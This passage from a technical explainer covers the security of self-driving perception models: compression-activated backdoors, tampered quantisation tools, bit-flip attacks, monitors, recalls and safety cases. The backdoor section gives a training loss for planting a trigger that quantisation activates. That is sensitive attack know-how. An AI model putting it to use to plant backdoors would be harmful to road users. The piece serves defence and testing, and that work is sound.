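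Their own method trains a narrower network from scratch on clean and corrupted scans, starting with the scenes that corruption affects least. The narrower network almost matched the full-size one for cars. With a different detector design, however, it scored 45.0 for pedestrians in clean scans, compared with 51.2 for the original detector. The tests used the same types of corruption as the training and ran on a desktop graphics processor, so a taxi team would need to repeat them on its own hardware with scans recorded in real weather.

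Quantisation may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, according to earlier findings cited in *Recti-Q* (2026). The paper also warns that unstable bounding boxes from a quantised detector can disturb prediction and planning, even when the detector remains accurate on clean images. Robust training methods designed for quantisation can help, but they usually require the full training data and compute-intensive retraining.

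A compressed model can also make new errors even when its average accuracy is unchanged. Suppose the original and compressed models each misread 200 of 10,000 test signs, but 80 of the compressed model's errors are on signs that the original read correctly. The team should examine those 80 images, since they may all show the same sign at dusk.

### Backdoors that compression activates

An ordinary backdoor works as soon as training ends, but the supplier of a pretrained network can plant one that has no effect until the team compresses the network.

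Small rounding errors make this possible. Suppose a trigger activates 100 inputs with a value of 1, and their weights feed the score for "speed limit". Forty weights are 0.06 and sixty are −0.04, so their contributions cancel:

40 × 0.06 − 60 × 0.04 = 0.

With a step of 0.1, the weights in the first group round to 0.1 and those in the second round to 0. The trigger now adds 40 × 0.1 = 4 to the score, even though rounding changes no weight by more than 0.04.

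The attacker finds such weights by training the full-precision network *f* and its quantised version *f*_Q together. With *T*(*x*) for an image containing the trigger and *y*\* for the attacker's label, a typical loss is

$$L(f(x),y)+\alpha L(f(T(x)),y)+\beta L(f_Q(T(x)),y^{*})$$

The first two terms reward correct answers before quantisation, with and without the trigger. The third rewards the wrong answer afterwards.

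*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a backdoor that compression activates, using German traffic signs with a white square as the trigger. Before compression, one network classified 98.6% of signs with the square correctly. After 8-bit quantisation, it gave the attacker's label for 99.9% of them, while its accuracy on ordinary signs was still 98.3%. Two other network designs gave the attacker's label 88% and 74% of the time on average, with large differences between training runs.

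The attacker does not need to control the compression. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that standard conversion tools activate with their default settings. Calibrating with unusual images also offers little protection. When Tian and colleagues used pictures of house numbers, the attack on the first network still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

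Tian and colleagues conclude that the team must test the model in the form that will run. This is necessary, but a standard backdoor scan of the compressed model may find nothing. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), 8-bit quantisation reduced the detection rate of the tested defences from 20% to zero, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The team should therefore scan both the original and the compressed model, and also search for patterns that change only the compressed model's answer.

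Developers can repair the model without knowing the trigger. The method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) measures how far rounding moves each weight, shifts the original weight part of that distance in the opposite direction, and quantises again. In the example above, shifting by half the rounding error changes 0.06 to 0.04 and −0.04 to −0.06. These round to 0 and −0.1, so the trigger now lowers the "speed limit" score by 6.

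On image classifiers at 8-bit precision, the method cut attack success from above 96% to about 5% or less. At 4-bit precision, up to 18% of attacks still succeeded, and in one case no correction kept accuracy within the chosen limit. When attack samples are available, Yang and colleagues' procedure picks the correction size that best suppresses the attack. A team without them has to choose by clean accuracy alone and may get a weaker result.

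### When the conversion tool is the problem

A clean network can acquire a backdoor during quantisation. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the rounding code in a quantisation tool. Their version rounds selected weights up or down to strengthen a trigger's effect and uses the remaining weights to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker must get the altered code into the tool but doesn't need access to the training process. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests. Yang and colleagues exclude tampered tools from the scope of their repair.

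A team can guard against a tampered quantisation tool by building the tool from reviewed source code and pinning its version. The team can also quantise the network with a second, independently obtained tool and investigate any large differences between the two results. Some legitimate tools choose rounding directions to improve accuracy, so a difference alone does not prove tampering.

Even an unmodified compiler changes a network slightly, because it merges and reorders operations to save time. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so their order can affect the final result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

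Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested three compilers and found that compilation changed the networks' outputs by less than a millionth. On 100 random images per network, no label changed. But they also built networks that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. The trigger had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled networks.

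They also searched 100 popular public models with no known tampering and found patterns that exploit compilation differences in 31. This shows that agreement on 100 random images is weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 3% of such images could still receive different labels. The result does not mean that 31 models would misread ordinary signs, because the search started from inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal.

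### Bit flips in memory

The weights can also change after the computer has loaded them. An 8-bit integer usually stores the number 5 as 00000101, where the leftmost bit counts as −128. If that bit flips, the value becomes

10000101 = −128 + 5 = −123.

With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 is stored as the signed 8-bit integer 5. Flipping the leftmost bit changes the integer to −123 and the weight to −1.23, while flipping the rightmost bit changes the integer only to 4. A 32-bit floating-point weight is more vulnerable, because flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.05 into a number with 38 digits.

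Radiation or a failing chip can cause such faults by accident, and most do little harm. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that the vast majority of parameters tolerate random changes. But flipping the sign bits of a few large weights in early layers crippled classifiers, object detectors and segmentation models, and the attack needed no training data.

Quantisation limits the damage from a flipped weight, but quantised networks often keep some values at higher precision, including biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. A large error in one bias can push a whole channel to its limit for every image. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) exploits this to reduce all ten tested models to chance accuracy with a median of at most 24 flips, assuming that the attacker can place faults ideally.

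The hard part of a fault attack is placing the faults in memory. One method, Rowhammer, accesses parts of a memory chip so often that the values in neighbouring cells change. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to do this on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and it reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%. An attacker using this method against a taxi would first have to run a program on hardware that shares memory with the perception model.

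Someone with that much access might have easier options than flipping bits. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which injected firmware altered sensor data and caused emergency braking or collisions in Apollo. It also notes that ROS, a widely used framework for connecting a vehicle's programs, does not authenticate new programs. Restricting what can run on the perception computer therefore helps against other attacks as well as bit flips.

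Several protections address the memory itself:

- Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically enough to repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Several flips in one group can defeat it.
- The computer can recompute the fingerprint of the weights at intervals and reload them from protected storage if it has changed. This leaves a gap between checks, and the program code needs the same check, because *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attacks that flip bits there.
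- Extra copies of the most sensitive weights cost less than copies of the whole network. *Maximal Brain Damage* reports that protecting only these can make a model substantially more resilient.
- A second, smaller model can check the first. In the bias attack, such a defence flagged more than 96% of inputs but could not restore the correct outputs, so the taxi would still need another way to stop safely.

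### Inputs that slow perception down

A correct detection can arrive too late. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), an extra 200 milliseconds costs 4 metres before braking begins.

Many detectors propose many candidate boxes, then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. An attacker can therefore try to slow the detector with a pattern that produces thousands of weak candidates, even if the detector reports none of them as objects.

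Ordinary bad conditions are a poor test for this weakness. Karimov and colleagues found that noise and blur hardly affected their camera detectors' processing time. In Han and colleagues' tests, corrupted LiDAR scans raised the original PointRCNN's average time only from 48.0 to 48.9 milliseconds. The same design took 669 milliseconds per scan on another dataset, so processing time depends heavily on the data and settings even without an attacker.

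The main defence is a fixed limit on work and time. If the detector keeps only the 300 highest-confidence candidates, it compares at most 44,850 pairs. But an attacker who can create 300 confident false candidates may push a real pedestrian off the list. Separate limits for different parts of the image make that harder, and the vehicle can treat a full list as a warning and slow down.

Each task also needs a deadline. Curran and colleagues distinguish hard deadlines, which the system must never miss, from rules that allow some misses, such as finishing at least eight of every ten images on time. When the detector misses a deadline, the tracker can briefly estimate the positions of known objects, but it cannot track a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected yet. After a few misses, the taxi should slow down or stop.

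Average times are not enough to set these deadlines. Han and colleagues also report the time within which 95% of scans finish, but at ten scans a second, one scan every two seconds still takes longer. The team should record the slowest cases on the vehicle's computer, with all other programs running. Curran and colleagues warn that power-saving changes to a processor's speed can make timing less predictable.

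### What a stolen model gives an attacker

An attacker who extracts the model from one taxi can compute gradients on it and design patterns offline, without visible trials on the street. This turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. In Wang and colleagues' tests of hidden traffic signs, white-box patterns worked more often than patterns transferred from another model.

An attacker can still use an 8-bit copy of the model to search for a pattern. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so Tian and colleagues used a standard approximation that replaces rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients.

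The attacker may copy the model file from storage or infer the network from signals the hardware leaks, such as timing or power use. Some attacks can work with only a partial copy. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) combines leaked information with bit flips. With 60% of one model's parameters recovered, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to 50%.

Evidence from driving software is more limited. Curran and colleagues cite an attack that used traces in a processor's cache to infer the location of a vehicle running a common localisation program. The attack shows that such software can leak information, but recovering a vehicle's position is much easier than recovering millions of weights.

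Encrypted storage, keys held in protected hardware and disabled debugging ports make the model harder to copy. A separate key for each vehicle prevents one stolen key from unlocking the whole fleet's files. These measures do not change the effect of an adversarial pattern once someone has the model, so white-box tests remain necessary.

### From the tested package to the fleet

A release procedure has to link the test results to the exact files that run in the taxi. UN Regulations 155 and 156 make cybersecurity and software updates part of vehicle approval.

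1. **Freeze and retest.** The team builds one package with the compiled network, its settings, the confidence thresholds and the sensor calibration. It repeats the tests for clear weather, fog, night, noise and attack on the vehicle's computer, and measures processing times. If anyone rebuilds the package with a new compiler version, the tests start again.
2. **Sign.** The signature covers every file in the package, because a changed threshold can hide a pedestrian as effectively as a changed weight. The signing key stays on a separate system, and two people must approve its use.
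3. **Verify at installation and start-up.** The vehicle installs updates only while parked. At each start, protected code checks the first program, which checks the next, until the computer has verified the model. This does not detect bits that flip later, so the memory checks continue during driving.
4. **Roll out in steps.** Ten taxis that each drive 300 km a day cover 21,000 km in a week. If no serious error occurs, the true rate could still be as high as one per 7,000 km. A small first group can therefore reveal gross faults, but it cannot replace the tests for rare ones.
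5. **Keep a way back.** Each taxi stores the previous approved package and returns to it if the new one fails its start-up checks. It must refuse older versions with known weaknesses, even if their signatures are valid. Curran and colleagues describe a similar problem in the secure version of ROS 2, where attackers can use outdated permission files to get around newer rules. A signed list of permitted versions lets the team withdraw a package without blocking the one it needs to return to.

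## Monitoring vehicles in service and correcting failures

A signed and fully tested model can still meet weather, streets or attacks that the tests left out. While driving, the taxi relies on runtime monitors, which check the perception system's inputs or outputs and can trigger a safe response. If the monitors miss the problem, the operator needs recordings to find the cause and a way to correct the whole fleet.

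### What runtime monitors measure

An uncertainty monitor uses the model's own probabilities. If a classifier gives each class *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, a common measure of its doubt is the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If a network assigns a sign a probability of 0.95 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit", the entropy is 0.29 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit. A monitor that needs more computation runs several separately trained networks and measures how much their answers differ.

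A driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, may have used a signal of this kind in January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the taxi stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The question suggests that the software detected some uncertainty, although the NTSB does not explain what triggered it.

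A wrong answer can have low entropy. The tampered network in *BadNets* misread a stop sign with 95% confidence, so an entropy monitor would probably have raised no alarm. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no box and so no probability to check.

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares the network's internal features for a new image, *z*, with its features for the training images. One standard measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

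$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here *μ* is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if an image's distance is larger than that of nearly all familiar images.

A small object may hardly change this total. With 500 independent, normally distributed features, *D*² averages 500 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 32. If a distant sofa moves one feature five standard deviations from its average, *D*² rises by only about 25. Scoring each region of the image separately reduces this problem but creates more opportunities for false alarms.

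Sahu and colleagues' attack detector made no errors on simulator recordings, but only for attacks included in its training. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does not always identify the dangerous ones. A bus with a new advertisement may raise a needless alarm, while a model can fail in low sun even though its training data included it.

Sensor health checks test for low contrast in an image, late data, a misaligned camera, or fewer LiDAR returns than usual from the road surface. Tesla's cars run such a check on their cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes crashes in which the check failed to detect common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only just before impact. A health check also doesn't detect a printed patch, because the camera is working normally when it records one.

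An ODD monitor compares the vehicle's position, speed, weather and visible distance with the limits of the ODD. The taxi has to react for a time *t* and then brake at a rate *a* within the visible distance *s*, which limits its speed *v*:

$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le s$$

When fog reduces visibility to 30 metres, a vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can travel at up to 54 km/h and still stop within the distance it can see. If visibility drops to 20 metres, the limit falls to about 43 km/h.

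Forecasts and maps can keep automated taxis away from some hazards. In April 2026, a Waymo taxi came to a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it then stopped operating its taxis at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction would not keep a taxi away from a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

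### False alarms and the cost of waiting

Even a monitor that raises a false alarm in 0.1% of frames produces 36 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each in service for ten hours a day, would have 360,000 a day.

The team can reduce false alarms by requiring the monitor to raise an alarm in more than one frame. The table assumes that errors in different frames are independent and that, when a problem is real, the monitor detects it in 90% of frames.

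| Rule | False alarms per taxi | Real problem recognised within five frames | Minimum wait after the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 36 an hour | Over 99.9% | None |
| Two in a row | One every 28 hours | 99% | 0.1 s |
| Three in a row | One every 28,000 hours | 87% | 0.2 s |
| Any three of five | One every 4,600 hours | 99% | 0.2 s |

These waits are short. But false alarms, like the false obstacles in sensor fusion, tend to come in bursts.

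Suppose a false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 36 alarms then form about seven bursts an hour, of which between four and five last at least three frames. To respond to less than one false alarm every ten hours, the taxi would need to wait for 21 alarms in a row. That takes two seconds, during which it travels 28 metres. Developers therefore need to count false alarms on continuous drives, since shuffling the test images breaks up the bursts.

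### Choosing a response

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Cuts braking distance at 5 m/s² from 19 metres at 50 km/h to 7 metres at 30 km/h | The taxi may still hit an object that no sensor detects |
| Stop | Removes the danger from the taxi's own speed | A stationary taxi can block traffic, and pulling over requires working perception |
| Hand over to a driver | Adds a person's view of the road | In five seconds the car travels 69 metres at 50 km/h, and a driverless taxi has no driver |
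| Call remote staff | Lets a person interpret an unusual scene | The answer may come late or be wrong |

Automated taxis can cause serious trouble when many of them stop at once. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo taxis stalled at unlit traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 taxis by hand. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these figures need confirmation from a better source.

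Remote help went wrong in the case of the school bus in Austin. A worker in Michigan answered "No" to the taxi's question, and the taxi passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automation. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote operators. A taxi company could require a second worker to confirm any answer that lets a taxi pass a possible school bus.

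A team can combine the responses by having the taxi slow down after two alarms in a row and stop only after a longer series. The taxi asks for remote help once it is stationary or moving slowly, when a twenty-second delay does not reduce the safety margin. The team needs to limit how often these stops can occur in one place, so that an attacker cannot exploit them like the watchdog in Ma's example.

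### Tesla's warnings in reduced visibility

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance software. The driver must supervise it, and it uses cameras without radar or LiDAR. Tesla introduced its monitor for degraded visibility when it began dropping radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents.

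According to the record, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in the further crashes that came to light through Tesla's answers. This is a perception failure. In the same crashes, the monitor also failed to recognise the poor visibility or warn the driver in time. Nothing in this account points to planning as the main cause, because a planner cannot brake for a car that is missing from its object list.

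Tesla began work on an improved monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA asked Tesla in a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for the monitor's alarm thresholds and counts of correct, false and missed alarms. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether changes that reduced needless slowdowns had any drawbacks.

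NHTSA had investigated needless slowdowns separately. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed that investigation on the same day as the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The requested counts could show whether Tesla reduced false braking by accepting more missed warnings, but the closure does not.

Tesla's answers were due in August. After another crash in October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

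### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its driverless taxis over three kinds of unusual road situation.

| Situation and filing date | Vehicles | Reported events | Remedy | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened a review of the remedy in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | One taxi, 20 April | Driving restrictions the same day | Final remedy in development in May; HeadTopics described that work as continuing in November |
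| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | 6 in Phoenix, 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Software update, 16–29 June | Freeway service began to resume on 25 June |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the school-bus violations to prediction and planning. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. Taxis that had slowed or stopped for a bus then calculated that they were blocking a priority vehicle and drove on. They had evidently detected the bus, since they reacted to it at first.

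The January incident in Austin is harder to classify. The software sent a query about the bus's signals, which suggests uncertain perception, but a person then answered it incorrectly. Another taxi passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed the remedy. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and has not yet established the causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but citations do not capture every violation. The first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

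On Waymo's account, the flood incident was mainly a planning failure, because the taxi detected water that might be too deep and only slowed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does not clearly separate perception failures from planning failures in the construction zones. Waymo states that the Phoenix taxis did not recognise ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area, it blames wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

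### Has anyone attacked a vehicle in traffic?

NHTSA and the NTSB attribute none of these events to an attacker, and their documents contain no confirmed malicious attack on perception in public traffic. The altered signs that fooled production cars in the studies described earlier were part of researchers' tests. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, but those taxis were responding to a real object.

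A handful of defect investigations cannot establish that no attack has happened. Suppose investigators recognise only one successful attack in twenty. The chance that twenty attacks leave no confirmed case is then

0.95²⁰ = 36%.

Investigators would also never learn of many attacks. A taxi that runs an altered stop sign on an empty street causes no crash, and the operator may record the event as an ordinary detection error. Even crashes can go uncounted. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

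The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against frequent, visible attacks than against isolated or minor ones. If altered signs were causing a crash every week at the same few junctions, somebody would probably notice the pattern. A single attempt, or one that only makes a taxi brake, could easily leave no public record.

### Recordings that can identify an attack

Investigators may first have to establish whether the automated system was driving. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked police car at a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and the driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not independently confirmed his account and that the car's logs could settle it.

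For each crash in the visibility investigation, NHTSA wants the software version, the timing of alerts, the speed at impact, logs from the car's internal network, video with and without annotations, and the planned path. Investigators can use these records to distinguish perception failures from planning failures. If the object list contains the car ahead but the planned path runs through that car, the planner failed.

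Separating an attack from an accident takes further evidence:

| Possible cause | Recordings needed | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or object | Original images, photographs of the object, earlier passes by other taxis | Errors begin when the pattern appears and stop when someone covers it |
| False LiDAR or radar signal | Raw returns before filtering, precise timing, the other sensors' data | Returns that no visible object explains, confined to one place and time |
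| Tampered model or memory | Fingerprint of the running weights, memory errors, access logs | The weights differ from the approved package |
| Backdoor from training | Approved model, history of its data and labels | One object triggers the same wrong answer in many scenes |
| Weather or glare | Exposure settings, weather data, drives in similar light | The same error occurs elsewhere without a suspicious object |

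Investigators can replay the raw data through the exact software the taxi was running. If the error recurs, the input or the model caused it. If it does not, they should check memory, timing, and anything that was not recorded.

Investigators can edit a suspicious sticker out of the images. If the model then reads the sign correctly, the sticker contributed to the error, but whoever put it there may not have intended that. Testing a hundred random stickers of the same size shows whether almost any sticker would have had the same effect. This comparison will not always reveal whether the sticker was designed to fool the model, because in simulator tests by Li and colleagues, a random patch on a car was nearly as harmful as an optimised one. Proof of intent may have to come from a witness or a street camera.

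Thirteen 8-megapixel cameras recording ten images a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel produce about 1.6 gigabytes of raw data a second. A taxi might therefore keep only the last 30 seconds, about 47 gigabytes, and save them after a trigger such as hard braking. If the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back in time, no such trigger occurs and the recording is not saved. Compressed video takes up less space, but compression can erase the faint pattern that investigators need to find.

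### Following one failure to a new release

Waymo's construction-zone recall includes dates for most steps of the correction, but Waymo does not describe its training data or tests. The account below uses those dates and fills the gaps between them with what a careful team would do.

1. **Triage.** Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the Phoenix events on 20 April, the day after five taxis had entered closed zones. To separate the causes, a team can replay each event with a corrected object list. If the planner now avoids the zone, perception was at fault. If it still drives in, the planner needs correcting, and perception may need it too.
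2. **Temporary restriction.** Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the taxis' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, so those measures had not covered every case. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
3. **New data.** The team searches the fleet's recordings for closures and cones, including drives in which nothing went wrong. It stages variations on a track, with different spacing, light and traffic, and keeps some of them for testing.
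4. **Retraining.** The new scenes join the full training set. Training on construction zones alone could make the model worse elsewhere.
5. **Regression tests.** These check that the new version still does what the old one did correctly. The school-bus fault shows why they must cover the whole vehicle's behaviour, since a change to prediction affected when taxis moved off. Passing replays of all thirteen construction events would still leave a possible failure rate of up to 21% on similar ones, so the team also needs the staged variations.
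6. **Release.** Waymo began to install the new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area events. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the taxi when it may be in one.

Restricting vehicle operation before updating the model is safer because a restriction can take effect within hours, even if the team does not yet know the cause of the failure. A rushed model update could add a second fault.

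### One model in every vehicle

Seven taxis made the same kind of mistake on one day because they ran the same software. When one person misjudges a row of cones, that does not make other drivers misjudge it too. If all the taxis in a large fleet share a flaw, it can cause errors every day even if each taxi rarely encounters it.

Software updates can spread both repairs and faults quickly through a fleet. Waymo's school-bus update reached more than 3,000 vehicles in twelve days, with no drivers to retrain, but the August release had spread the original fault just as efficiently. A stepwise rollout limits the damage from a bad version. Running two different models in the fleet would limit it further, but both would need testing.

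Vehicles can share perception software with other products. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes, which describe one vision encoder (the part of a network that turns images into features) for FSD, Tesla's robotaxis and its humanoid robot Optimus. A weakness in that encoder could affect all three products, so a failure in one should prompt tests of the others.

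The speed of a correction also depends on who controls the vehicles. Waymo owns its taxis and knows which software each one runs, so it could restrict them on the day of the flood. Most Tesla cars belong to their drivers, and in March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on which cars had received the improved visibility monitor that Tesla began developing in June 2024.

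## Assembling the evidence for approval

Before a vehicle can be approved, its manufacturer has to argue that it is safe enough. The evidence consists of risk ratings, data records, test reports and release files from the earlier stages. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A short safety case for pedestrian detection

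A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the taxi detects pedestrians in fog early enough to stop". The evidence might be a report on 3,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the encounters took place on many streets and the team kept them out of the training data.

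The main claim might be that, within its ODD, the taxi detects pedestrians early enough that the remaining risk of hitting one is acceptable. The team could divide this claim into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The taxi detects pedestrians within its stopping distance in every listed condition | The test drives cover the ODD and played no part in training | Miss rates for fog, rain and darkness, with the number of independent encounters | A condition that nobody listed |
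| 2. The sensors rarely miss the same pedestrian | They fail for different reasons | Double misses measured in each condition | A shared weakness, such as fog |
| 3. An attacker within stated limits cannot hide a pedestrian until it is too late to stop | The team attacked the complete vehicle, knowing its defences, and failed | Adaptive attacks in simulation and on a track, including clothing and LiDAR removal | A better attack |
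| 4. The taxis run the system that the team tested, and nobody has tampered with it | Signatures and provenance records cover every file | Fingerprints, tests on the vehicle's computer, history of data and borrowed networks | A backdoor planted in data that the records show as genuine |
| 5. The operator can find and correct failures in service | Monitors expose errors, and restrictions take effect quickly | Monitor error counts, records of past corrections | Misses that trigger no recording |

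The main claim depends on all five being true. If the team is 95% confident in each and its doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵ = 77%. If at most one of the five can be false, the chance is 75%. So a case can leave considerable doubt about the main claim even when every part looks convincing.

Claim 3 is the weakest. For claim 1, a record of 3,000 independent encounters in fog without a miss puts the miss rate in similar fog below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Suppose the team also tries 300 adversarial patterns on the taxi and none works. By the same formula, at most about 1% of such patterns work. But if the true share is 1%, an attacker who tries 300 patterns has a

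1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

chance of finding at least one that does. The test is therefore compatible with near-certain success for an attacker who puts in as much effort as the team did, and a better search method would need fewer attempts.

Published results give further reason for doubt. The best detector in Li and colleagues' tests scored only about 60 against adversarial clothing, and Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h. The team should limit claim 3 to attackers with a stated level of knowledge, equipment and number of attempts. The team also needs to argue separately that the taxi limits harm when an attack succeeds, for instance by slowing down when LiDAR points scatter. The company must then decide openly whether to accept the remaining risk.

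### ISO/PAS 8800: from requirements to operation

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to build such an argument for an AI component in a road vehicle. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

Hawkins sets out what the specification requires in each phase of its AI safety lifecycle:

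1. Requirements: the team defines the inputs the AI system has to handle and derives AI safety requirements from those of the vehicle. If the system meets a requirement for only some inputs, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle.
2. Design: the team justifies its choice of AI method and adds measures against the errors that remain. It also assesses how the vehicle's computer differs from the one used in development, which would include the effects of compression.
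3. Data: the team analyses how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement and defines countermeasures.
4. Verification and validation: the team tests each component and then the integrated AI system against the AI safety requirements. Validation checks whether the vehicle-level requirements hold once the AI system is in the vehicle.
5. Operation: the team defines requirements for safety measures in service, and failures found there lead to changes in the data and design.

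The dataset has its own lifecycle, from collection and safety analysis to maintenance. Each data requirement must trace back to an AI safety requirement. If the operator later finds that the model misses signs at dusk, the team can trace the failure to the data requirement that should have prevented it.

### The stop-sign detector as a worked example

Hawkins applies part of this lifecycle to BSI's traffic-sign detector. Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They work out the acceptable chance of missing a sign from the number the vehicle will encounter. They work out how often the model must detect a sign from the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. This produces the requirement mentioned earlier, detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames, and a third requires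 the reported position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Each step of this translation can weaken the argument. Suppose the vehicle encounters 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, and each sign appears in the same number of frames. A model that detects 190 of them in every frame where they appear, and never detects the other ten, would still reach 95% detection across all frames. The requirement should therefore apply to each sign separately, or the team should also limit how many signs the model misses completely.

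The second requirement still allows false detections in 1% of frames. As in the sensor-fusion example, that is 360 an hour, so the tracker or planner has to filter out nearly all of them.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and points out that the team has to justify this threshold. A detector that finds a stop sign in 90% of frames and never reports a false one can reach an average precision of 0.90 for that class, yet it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

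The team trains many candidate models, discards those that fail the performance or robustness requirement, and chooses the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. It records each decision in a development log. Training starts from an automated truck's network to save time, and Hawkins justifies this reuse by the similarity of the driving scenes. For claim 4 in the pedestrian case, a team would also need evidence of who trained the truck's network and on what data, because a backdoor could survive the further training.

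Hawkins wants to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. His fog test does not establish this, because he tested only the model on the hazy images and reports no human results for them.

Hawkins deliberately leaves attacks out of the example, limiting it to the model's own insufficiencies and a single pass through the lifecycle. A team that copied his list of road conditions into a real safety case would have no evidence on altered signs, so it would have to add attack types from its TARA.

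### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the AI component, while two other documents cover the complete automated vehicle. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It lists many hazards and easily forgotten topics and requires independent assessment, but does not set a pass mark for perception. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles at Levels 3 and 4.

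A team can use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the work, ISO/PAS 8800 for the neural networks, and UL 4600 to check the finished argument for omissions. Standards bodies revise these documents, so the safety case should state which edition of each it follows.

### UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates

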